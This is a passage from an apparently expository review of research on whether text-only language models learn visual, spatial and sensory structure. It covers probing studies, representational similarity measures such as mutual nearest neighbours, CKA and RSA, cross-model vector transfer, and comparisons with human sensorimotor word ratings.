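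Some of this geography can be recovered without a neural network. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) reports that word co-occurrences recover some properties of maps, presumably because people mention neighbouring places together. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data and found curved structures for time and space in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A linear probe can predict dates well from such a curve, so its success doesn't show that the model represents dates along a straight line.

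### Prompts to "see" and "hear"

All of these experiments treat a model's representations as fixed by training. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, asked whether a prompt could change them. They gave models from the text-only Qwen3 family captions of images or sounds, and told them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. Each model then wrote a continuation, usually of 128 tokens. The researchers averaged the model's vectors over all layers and all tokens of the continuation to get one vector per caption.

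To measure the effect, they compared Qwen3's vectors for the captions with the vectors that DINOv2, a model trained only on images, computed for the matching pictures. For sound they used BEATs, a model trained on audio. The measure is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap N'_k(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of the k items nearest to item i in one model, and $N'_k(i)$ is the same set in the other. Suppose k is 10 and the item is a photograph of a kettle. If three of the ten captions nearest to the kettle's caption belong to the ten pictures nearest to its picture, the item scores 0.3. With 1,024 items, as in the main image test, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

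The prompt to see raised Qwen3-32B's score against the image model and lowered it against the audio model, and the prompt to hear had the opposite effects. For example, without either prompt, the model wrote about where people eat a Thai dish of fried rice in an omelette, and the nearest captions included ones about a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in Korea. With the prompt to see, it described rice, egg and shrimp, and the nearest captions were about other plates of food.

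The effect depends on the text the model writes. Adding the cue lowered the score when the vectors came from the caption alone, before any continuation. Rewriting the continuations to remove sensory language also lowered it, and rewriting a visual continuation as an auditory one moved the vectors towards the audio model. Adding ten random visual words to each caption made the match worse, so the visual details have to suit the scene. At 256 tokens, even the wrong cue gave a better match than no cue, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from having a fuller description of any kind. At 512 tokens, the match declined as the text drifted off the subject.

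"Perceive" therefore overstates what happens. The model has learned from text what fried rice looks like, and writing that down produces vectors that contain information about appearance. But the result shows that a measurement on a bare caption can underestimate what a text-only model has learned about how things look.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the cue helped with questions about images. A small vision-language model captioned the pictures, and Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions from the captions. Telling Qwen3-14B to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 on 2,334 questions. Its scores on arithmetic and translation did not improve. The gain is small, and the test doesn't establish that the shift in representation caused it. The cue also can't supply facts that a caption omits, and the researchers warn that it may lead a model to invent details.

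### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can partly succeed even on an untrained network, as Alain and Bengio found. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, controlled for this in a test with short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums. They used probes to try to recover the number of each shape, or the matching picture, from a model's vectors for the code. The probes did better on trained models than on a randomly initialised one, so their success depended partly on training. They did about as well on text-only Qwen2.5 and Mistral models as on the versions later trained with images. In these two families, at least, visual training had not made the representation of text noticeably more visual.

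Another complication is that text states many perceptual facts outright, such as the coordinates of cities and the codes for named colours. Rotated worlds are one control for this. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 colour codes with no examples, it produced the right name only 7.3% of the time, so it had not simply memorised the lists, or at least couldn't retrieve them in that format. Simple word counts are also a useful baseline. If they do nearly as well as the language model, as they did for colour, the finding mostly reflects how people write.

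If a model learned its map from printed coordinates instead of inferring geography from indirect evidence in language, the result is weaker evidence about what text can teach in general. But for someone who hopes to limit a system by withholding images, it makes no difference whether the system got a fact from a table or inferred it.

It matters whether the system can use the fact. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of use in single neurons, individual units of the network, that respond to location or date. When they fixed one "time neuron" in the 7-billion-parameter model at different values, the model predicted different decades for a famous song, book and film. When they set a "space neuron" to zero, the loss on the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna rose by 1.97, which means the model gave the correct word about a seventh of its former probability. These experiments show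 that the neurons affect the model's predictions, but not how widely the model relies on them, because Gurnee and Tegmark listed only the sentences where the loss rose most.

The most direct evidence that models can represent structure without using it comes from Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They arranged unrelated words on a hidden line or grid. For grids, they gave models a long sequence of words made by stepping at random between neighbours. For lines, they listed random pairs of neighbours. Four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute, learned to represent the hidden layout. Words close together on the grid got similar vectors, although nothing in training had linked them.

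The models could continue the sequence when it was at the start of their own response, but accuracy dropped sharply when it was in the user's message and they had to name the next word a few tokens later. The vectors reflected the grid at least as well in the second case as in the first, so a poorer representation can't explain the failure.

In a harder task, models had to infer a rule. After the sequence, the prompt gave up to ten examples that each paired a word with the one two steps below it on the grid, then a new word to pair in the same way. The open models got about 40% right on 4 × 4 grids and did worse in most other settings. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out reasoning before they answer, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. With the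 coordinates, the Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly. The study did not test any models released in 2026, and newer models may do better.

Two other results suggest that such representations are partly usable, rather than inert, as Lepori and colleagues call them. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a model inferred a hidden 4 × 4 grid from words that each stood for one of its points, and favoured valid steps that the researchers had withheld from the prompt. Favouring those steps required the layout, although only for predicting the next word. In *Priors in Time* (2025), editing one component of a model's representation of a nine-point graph changed the model's predictions as the graph implied for four of the nine points.

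These layouts existed only in the prompt, whereas a model learns the order of colours or the position of Mount Etna from many different sentences throughout training. Structure learned that way may be much easier for the model to use, and the neuron experiments on Llama 2 suggest that it does use some of it. Nobody has shown the same for the colour structure in BERT. Abdou and colleagues measured how the words were arranged but did not alter the arrangement to see whether the model's predictions changed.

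## Comparing the geometry of language and vision models

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, such as colour or latitude. Researchers can also compare two models directly. They give captions to a model trained only on text and the matching pictures to a model trained only on images, then check whether both models represent the same items as similar. If so, each model learned those similarities without the other's kind of data.

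*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about such comparisons, that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners see of the world outside.

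Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to converge for three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

A lot depends on whether they are right. They infer that text-only models would get some visual grounding without any images, and that the main benefit of adding images could simply be that a model needs less data. (They don't claim that a text-only model could process raw pixels straight away.)

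### The argument from co-occurrence

The theoretical argument starts from an idealised world made of separate events. A camera turns each event into one image and a writer turns it into one sentence. Different events always give different images and different sentences, so either the image or the sentence is enough to identify the event.

A learner then receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether the two occurred close together in time or came from random moments. Huh and colleagues show that the best possible learner of this kind gives observations a and b vectors whose dot product equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

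$$K_{\text{PMI}}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}.$$

Here $P(a)$ is how often $a$ occurs overall, and $P(a \mid b)$ is how often it occurs near $b$. If a lit burner makes up 1% of all observations but 20% of those near a kettle, the value is log 20, or about 3.0. For a dog that also makes up 1% overall but only 0.5% near a kettle, the value is log 0.5, or about −0.7. The kettle's vector therefore points in a similar direction to the burner's and a different direction from the dog's.

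Every event has exactly one image and one sentence, so burner sentences occur near kettle sentences as often as burner images occur near kettle images. A text-only learner and an image-only learner therefore have the same table of co-occurrence frequencies to learn.

The argument's weak point is the one-to-one assumption. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this assumption makes the table identical in every modality, so the argument assumes most of its conclusion. The assumption also doesn't hold for real images and text, because thousands of different photographs fit the sentence "a kettle on a stove", and no photograph shows that somebody believes in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof covers only the one-to-one case. They suggest that in other cases two models will become similar only as far as the information in their inputs overlaps,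 and they leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

They also tested the idea on colour by counting which colours occur together in a set of small photographs. The counts gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as text-only models and human perception do. This is encouraging, but colour is an easy case because people have a common word for every large region of the colour range.

### Counting shared neighbours

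Most of the evidence uses the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, the same measure that rose when researchers prompted a text-only model to "see". For each item i, $s_i$ is the share of its k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, and the score is the average of $s_i$ over all n items.

This example uses five image-caption pairs: a steel kettle on a burner, a copper pan on a burner, a copper kettle on a shelf, a dog on a lawn and a cat on a lawn. The captions don't mention the metals. The table lists each item's two nearest neighbours, closest first.

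| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | $s_i$ for k = 1 | $s_i$ for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel kettle | pan, copper kettle | copper kettle, pan | 0 | 1 |
| Copper pan | steel kettle, copper kettle | steel kettle, copper kettle | 1 | 1 |
| Copper kettle | pan, steel kettle | steel kettle, pan | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | cat, copper kettle | cat, steel kettle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cat | dog, copper kettle | dog, copper kettle | 1 | 1 |
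| Score | | | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With two nearest neighbors per item (k = 2), the language and vision models' neighbors match almost perfectly, because both models place kitchenware near other kitchenware. The match is weaker with k = 1, because the copper kettle's image is closest to the copper pan's, while its caption is closest to the other kettle's. With n = 5 items, unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2, so both scores overstate how similar the models are.

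Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and set k to 10, which makes the chance score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher against image models. Scores were higher still against CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures to captions. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

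However, the cross-modal scores rose only to 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, which is still far above chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

An item's neighbours depend on what else is in the set. The dog's second neighbour in the table is a kettle because nothing better was available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that using only 1,024 Wikipedia images had a similar effect. They kept the original images as queries but searched for neighbours in a much larger set, first a million images from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the web.

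With k = 10, the score for DINOv2 (trained only on images) and OpenLlama (trained only on text) fell from 0.135 to 0.008. On average, the two lists of ten shared 1.35 items in the small set and 0.08 in the largest. With k = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

Any two models might score lower as the pool of possible neighbours grows, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLlama scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at k = 1 as the pool grew from 1,024 items to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. The models in each pair had nearly the same training, which makes agreement more likely. But the score for DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned in different ways, also fell much less than the scores for the image-text pairs.

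By contrast, the score stayed stable when k grew with the size of the set. At k = n/100, it measures agreement on the nearest 1% of items, which is 10 out of 1,024 or 150,000 out of 15 million. The 150,000 images closest to a photograph of a kettle can include many other kinds of kitchenware, and two models can agree on most of that group but order it differently. In a large set, the models can reasonably choose different nearest neighbours. An image model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one that names the same make.

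This is good evidence that the two kinds of model share broad categories and differ in the finer order. Even the fine agreement is well above chance, though. Chance alone would give a score of less than a millionth for 15 million images, so 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance isn't the issue, since two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. That is a fair objection to the claim of convergence, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the representations are partly similar. They also report that most of the matches left in the largest sets were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

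Poor captions explain only part of the drop. When a Gemini model rewrote the captions of the million Wikipedia images at about 500 words each, the scores were higher but still fell as the set grew. Smaller tests with video and audio, on up to 100,000 items, showed the same pattern.

Koepke and colleagues then relaxed the one-to-one pairing by giving each image up to 11 captions, or each caption up to 12 images. The score dropped again, but this drop is harder to interpret because an image's nearest neighbours may now be other pictures with the same caption, while the caption's neighbours have to belong to different scenes. Koepke and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of a flaw in the measure.

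### Measures that use every distance

Unlike neighbour lists, which ignore most of the geometry, two other measures use all of it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two rankings. A kettle, a pan and a dog, for example, give three distances. If both models put the kettle and pan closest together but disagree about which of the other two distances is larger, the rank correlation is 0.5.

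Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the main directions in which items vary. Let X and Y hold the two models' vectors, with one row per item and each column centred on zero. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

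Unrelated vectors often score above 0 on CKA, although they should score 0. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. If the vectors have thousands of dimensions and there are only 1,024 items, some directions in the two models will line up by chance, and this happens more in wider models. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more comparisons. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, and models with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920. Since larger models are both wider and deeper, CKA can rise with size even if nothing else changes.

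Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is the value that 95% of the shuffled scores stay below, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

Suppose a large model has a CKA of 0.50 with an image model and shuffled scores of up to 0.40. Its calibrated score is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. A small model with a CKA of 0.40 and shuffled scores of up to 0.10 has a calibrated score of 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, so it ranks higher than the large model after calibration. When the reported figure is the best match over all layers, each shuffled score must also be the best match over all layers.

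Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models on the Wikipedia data. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85, because that score's chance level depends on k and n, not on the width of the vectors. Small-scale distances also did not match after calibration. They conclude that models' representations become more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

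Koepke and colleagues dispute Gröger and colleagues' use of the word "local". With 1,024 items and k = 10, a neighbourhood is the nearest 1% of the set, a coarse level at which agreement between language and vision models still holds in Koepke and colleagues' own tests. They seem to be right, since Gröger and colleagues did not test larger sets. The calibration is sound, and Koepke and colleagues use it too.

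### How close the two kinds of model come

A similarity score between a language model and a vision model is easier to interpret when compared with the score between two good models that take the same kind of input. Koepke and colleagues made this comparison using long generated captions for images from ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Language models were 83–92% as similar to vision models as vision models were to one another when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% as similar when measured with RSA.

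The two measures disagree because CKA gives most weight to a few large differences between items. For DINOv2 and OpenLlama, the three main directions of variation accounted for 80% of the CKA score. The RSA score was 0.75 when the researchers kept only these three directions, and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. It hardly fell for two vision models or two language models. Each model's own ordering of the items depends on the extra directions, so they aren't just noise.

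It is probably too simple to say that language and vision models agree on categories and disagree only within them. Among photographs of a single category, the RSA score between language and vision models was 77–85% of the vision ceiling, a larger share than for the whole set. If the models disagreed only within categories, that share should be smaller, though the percentages are not strictly comparable because the two tests have different ceilings. Agreement between categories was also incomplete, at 0.79 compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

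The cause of the remaining gap is also uncertain. On the original Wikipedia images, longer captions raised the RSA score from 0.48 to 0.64, and the gains stopped at about 250 words. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two modalities organise the same details differently. But captions longer than that might add little new visual information. Even a 500-word caption is unlikely to give the exact angle of a kettle's spout or the texture of a tea towel, and such details may determine how an image model orders similar photographs.

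### Whether more capable models are more similar

The hypothesis also predicts that language models become more similar to vision models as they become more capable. Koepke and colleagues tested whether newer models follow this trend, using 55 language models and the original Wikipedia images. They fitted a line relating the older models' similarity to DINOv2 to their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used it to predict the newer models' similarity. In every case, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average ($R^2$ between −1.75 and −0.58). The predictions were better when capability was measured by text prediction or by a test of everyday common sense, but most recent models already do well on the common-sense test.

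Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, measured how similar 21 language models were to DINOv3, a newer image-only model, and correlated that similarity with the language models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The correlation varied widely with the captions used. It was 0.26 with short synthetic captions, 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the trend seems to depend more on how clean the captions are than on how long they are.

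These results can be reconciled if similarity to image models rises as language models improve and then levels off. Herbst and colleagues asked whether better models tend to be more similar to an image model across a range that includes old and weak ones, so they would still find a positive trend. Koepke and colleagues asked whether new models follow the trend set by older ones, and would find that they don't. Both studies also measured the trend in sets of about 1,000 items, where the score reflects broad categories. With a million items, the trend vanished at k = 10 but returned at k = n/100.

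The trend also depends on which ability is tested. With the careful descriptions, similarity correlated with scores on school science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Knowing which objects belong together helps with science questions but not much with arithmetic. A text-only model's similarity to an image model is therefore a poor guide to its general ability.

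The same study helps put the raw scores in context. With good captions, the best pairs of text-only and image-only models scored above 0.3, while pairs within one modality scored around 0.5. Surprisingly, the best text-image pairs scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which are explicitly trained to match pictures to captions. Those two models are useful because they place each caption near its own picture, which doesn't require the captions to have the same neighbours as the pictures. The score can therefore be modest even when a model connects text and images well.

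Herbst and colleagues also found that the similarity was strongest in later layers, though never in the last, and that about 100 dimensions out of several thousand were enough to preserve it. Stronger compression destroyed it, so the three directions that dominate CKA are too few to account for all the shared neighbours.

### Similarity without training

Some similarity between models may come from the design of the networks rather than from what they learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with randomly initialised versions. The average CKA between models was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones, so training made the models less alike in this test.

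Usama and Chang used the uncorrected form of CKA on 800 items, so accidental matches between wide vectors probably inflate both scores. This can't fully explain the untrained models' higher similarity, because their neighbour lists also overlapped more, at 0.592 against 0.435 for the trained models. They attribute the higher similarity to features that all these networks share, such as the way each layer adds to the vector it receives.

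All 14 models process text, so the experiment doesn't directly compare language models with image models. There is less reason to expect an untrained language model and an untrained image model to match, because they start from different inputs. But the experiment does show that a high similarity score between two transformers isn't enough to establish that they learned the same thing.

Similar representations did not imply similar reasoning, either. The models' representations were slightly more alike on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although arithmetic showed the opposite pattern. A linear probe trained to predict one model's correct answers worked weakly on the others, but removing the information it used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. As with the probes on text-only models, researchers have to intervene on a model's representations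 to find out whether it uses the information in them.

### Moving a word from one model to another

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used an intervention to test whether a direction that makes a text-only model more likely to output "elephant" could also make a vision model more likely to report an elephant.

They began by finding a direction for each word. At a given layer, a small change to the model's vectors alters its later output, and the Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Let $J_\ell$ be the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the final layer, averaged over many texts, and let $u_t$ be the vector with which the final layer scores word t. Then

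$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

is the direction at layer ℓ that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The set of these vectors is the model's J-space. Two models could have similar representations and still differ here, since J-space depends on what the later layers do.

Next, the researchers looked for a rotation that turns one model's J-space into the other's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can only work if the words have the same arrangement in both. Suppose "kettle" is at (1, 0) and "pan" at (0, 1) in the first model, and they are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the second. A quarter turn maps the first pair onto the second. If "elephant" is at (2, 1) in the first model, the same turn predicts that it will be at (−1, 2) in the second. The researchers can test that prediction because they didn't use "elephant" to find the turn.

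For the main test, they fitted the rotation on 1,446 words, then took a vector for "elephant minus dog" from Llama 3.1, a text-only model. They rotated this vector and added it to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL's representation of one half of an image showing two dogs side by side. Across 24 such pairs of objects and four source models (one of them multimodal), Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in that half in 92% of tests. A rotation fitted on mismatched words never worked. On plain grey images, which contained no object to replace, the success rate was 26%.

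This result partly reflects Qwen3-VL's training on images paired with text, which had already adapted its image vectors to a language model. Developers use similar simple maps to attach image encoders to language models. Word statistics also explain part of the result. Rotating GloVe vectors, an older type of word vector built by counting which words occur together, succeeded in 51% of tests, compared with 74% for J-space vectors reduced to the same number of dimensions.

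A cleaner test used 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Each had learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which it received only as numbers. Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation on some of the category names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a rotated word vector from a language model to an image raised the odds of the matching category about twentyfold. A vector from a classifier also made a language model more likely to produce the right name. All 437 combinations of models showed some transfer in both directions.

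On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the transferred effect was only 20–23% as strong as the effect of the receiving model's own vector. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The correct category gained more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The language model's vector therefore mostly indicated the right kind of thing, and only sometimes the exact thing. This agrees with what Koepke and colleagues found using a completely different method, counting neighbours.

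DINOv2 and DINOv3, the image-only models in the neighbour tests, showed no such match in J-space. They scored 0.140, below the 0.174 of a baseline with random layers. Murphy and Brostow conclude that for this match, a model needs a final stage that sorts inputs into meaningful categories and trains together with the rest of the network. The classifiers had such a stage, and people chose its categories. Some of the common structure may therefore come from how people divide up the world, which their language also reflects, and not from the images alone.

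### Which claims survive

There is good evidence that models trained only on text and models trained only on images group many of the same things together, far more often than chance, and this remains true after calibration. In models that learn to name or classify things, this shared structure also affects their outputs. The similarity increases with model capability in small sets with clean captions, but there is no good evidence that it keeps increasing without limit.

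The evidence does not support the claim that language and vision models converge on a single representation. The two kinds of model barely agree on which items are closest neighbours in large sets, and their overall geometry is much less similar than that of two vision models. The claim that images only reduce the amount of training data needed is also unproven, because longer descriptions and stronger language models have not closed the gap. But nobody has shown that the gap is permanent, and Koepke and colleagues left the joint scaling of language and vision models to future work.

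*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed account of what the models would be converging on, and that similarity depends on the test data as well as on the models. Landau and Keren separate a weaker reading of the hypothesis, that models learn similar statistical structure, from a stronger one, that they are recovering the structure of reality. These measurements could confirm only the weaker reading, because two models can share a mistake, or a human habit of classification, and still score highly.

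A text-only system probably learns reasonably well which visible things belong together, but much less of the detail that distinguishes one photograph of a kettle from another.

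## Comparing models with human judgements and brains

Comparing a language model with an image model can show whether they group the same items together, but not whether either groups things as people do. Comparing both with people helps because people have the senses a text-only model lacks. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that if a model with perceptual training and a model without it have the same representations, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand. If their representations differ, the paper argues, the two can't be equally good models of the human mind, and new data from people should eventually show which is better.

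### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It uses two existing collections of human ratings of words, the Glasgow Norms (829 people) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 people), which have about 4,442 words in common. The ratings cover 18 dimensions. Six are senses, including touch and sensations inside the body, and five are actions with a body part, such as the hand or foot. The other seven include how pleasant a thing is and how easy it is to imagine. For "kettle", a person might rate how much they experience it by hearing.

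Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions and words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. For each dimension, the researchers compared the model's ratings with people's average ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which (ignoring ties) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between word i's rank in the two lists. Suppose people rank four words for hearing as "bell", "kettle", "towel", "justice", and a model swaps the first two. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

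On most of the seven dimensions outside the senses and action, the models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5. Agreement was significantly weaker for the senses and for action. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the study's preprint, gives some of the correlations for the OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both exceeded 0.90 on pleasantness. On the visual dimension, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions with the foot or leg, it was 0.38 and 0.58.

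People also disagree with one another, so the researchers checked whether one run of a model resembled individual people less than those people resembled each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 combinations of model and dimension outside the senses and action, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for action.

GPT-4 produced all six of the sensory and action matches. Gemini had also trained on images but matched people on none of those eleven dimensions. According to the preprint, GPT-4's sensory matches were sight, touch, taste and sensations inside the body. Photographs don't convey taste, so something other than images probably explains part of GPT-4's lead.

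Xu and colleagues also tested whether the image-trained models gained most on dimensions closely tied to vision, as they should if image training helps. They measured how closely people's ratings on each dimension follow their visual ratings. The correlation is 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. The models did gain more on dimensions with higher correlations, and the differences in correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

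This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not published. GPT-3.5 also had little room to improve on pleasantness but a lot on ease of imagining, where it scored only 0.26, so a better text-only model might have made similar gains. In a commentary, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome the study as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts. Separating these cleanly would require models that differ only in their exposure to images.

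Raja Marjieh and colleagues got a more favourable result for text in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024). They gave GPT models only written descriptions and had them judge how similar pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes or musical timbres are. The models' judgements correlated significantly with people's in all six cases, and their colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel. GPT-4's image training did not produce an improvement specific to vision.

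The two findings are compatible because the tasks require different information. Written descriptions can include numbers, such as a colour's code, which contain much of the information needed to compare two colours. Rating how much people experience a kettle with their torso requires information that people rarely write down, as well as information about how they use the rating scale.

### Teaching a model to rate like a person

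A model may therefore get a low score because it uses the rating scale badly, even if it knows the relevant facts. Xu and colleagues repeated some of their tests with other sets of human ratings and got similar results. But they chose dimensions on which models already agreed strongly with people, so this check can't explain the low scores on other dimensions.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to raise the low scores by fine-tuning GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Before fine-tuning, its visual ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, so image training alone had not made them human-like. They then fine-tuned it on people's ratings of English words. On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, the similarity between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.192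 to 0.724.

This training used only words and numbers. It might have supplied missing information or taught the model to express information it already contained. One result suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. A version trained on Dutch ratings of the senses also moved closer to people's English ratings for action, from 0.105 to 0.345, although its training data contained no action ratings. But the training format mattered a lot, as a version trained on questions and answers about the senses improved much less on the rating task.

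Models also differ from people when asked to list a concept's properties instead of rating it. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two such experiments from cognitive science with 21 models and found a large and consistent gap between models and people in how they ground abstract concepts. It also found evidence of internal features related to grounding in Google's Gemma models, so a model may represent more than its answers show.

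None of these scores directly measures competence. A model might underestimate how much people experience a kettle through their hands and still answer correctly that the handle gets hot.

### Adding images to the same language model

A fairer test of image training compares a vision-language model with the text-only model it was built from, giving both only text. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models, including six such pairs, in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*.

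One of their tests uses 349 sets of three sensory adjectives, such as "dry", "waterless" and "wet". A model gets a set right if its vector for "dry" is closer to the one for "waterless" than to the one for "wet", so guessing would score 50%. The other test has 1,400 four-option questions about the senses, such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder, or which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation. The table gives the percentage correct for each pair of models, with the text-only model's score first.

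| Text-only model | Vision-language model | Adjectives | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | VisualBERT | 72.2 → 64.2 | not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 57.6 → 58.5 | 38.3 → 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 67.1 → 66.8 | 43.0 → 45.6 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat | 61.3 → 61.6 | not tested |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 63.3 → 63.0 | 49.4 → 51.0 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | not tested | 62.3 → 63.9 |

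Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the vision-language models have no clear advantage is right for the adjectives. On the questions, however, the vision-language model scored higher in all four pairs, by 2.3 points on average. A gain of this size in one pair could easily be chance, but four gains in the same direction suggest a small benefit.

People scored 86% on the questions, against 69% for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models did worst on tasks such as rotating a symbol or imagining the position of a body. The text-only Qwen-Max scored highest on these visual questions, at 61.1%, while its image-trained relative Qwen-VL-Max scored 55.3%. All these models are old now, so the gap between them and people matters less than the comparisons between text-only models and their image-trained relatives.

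Another weakness of the adjective test is that a model that fails it may still be able to explain the difference between wet and dry. "Wet" and "dry" appear in much the same sentences, so a model that learns to predict text is likely to give them similar vectors. Spelling also affects the vectors, and some models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, report a much larger benefit. They compared the text-only Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.2 Vision, which adds an image encoder and extra layers to it. They grouped questions from seven standard tests by concreteness, a measure of how directly people can experience what a word refers to ("kettle" is concrete, "fairness" is abstract). In the smaller pair of models, the vision model answered 77.5% of questions correctly and the text-only model 68.0%. In the larger pair, the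 scores were 85.5% and 78.8%. The gap was widest for the most concrete questions. The larger vision model's ratings of concreteness were also somewhat closer to people's.

There are two reasons to doubt this apparently strong evidence for grounding. The first is a suspicious score on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects. The smaller text-only model got 35.3% right, while its vision counterpart got 71.9%. Guessing would give 50%, since each question has two possible answers, so the text-only model probably had trouble with the answer format. Many PIQA questions are probably concrete, so this failure may have exaggerated the trend that Roy and colleagues were looking for.

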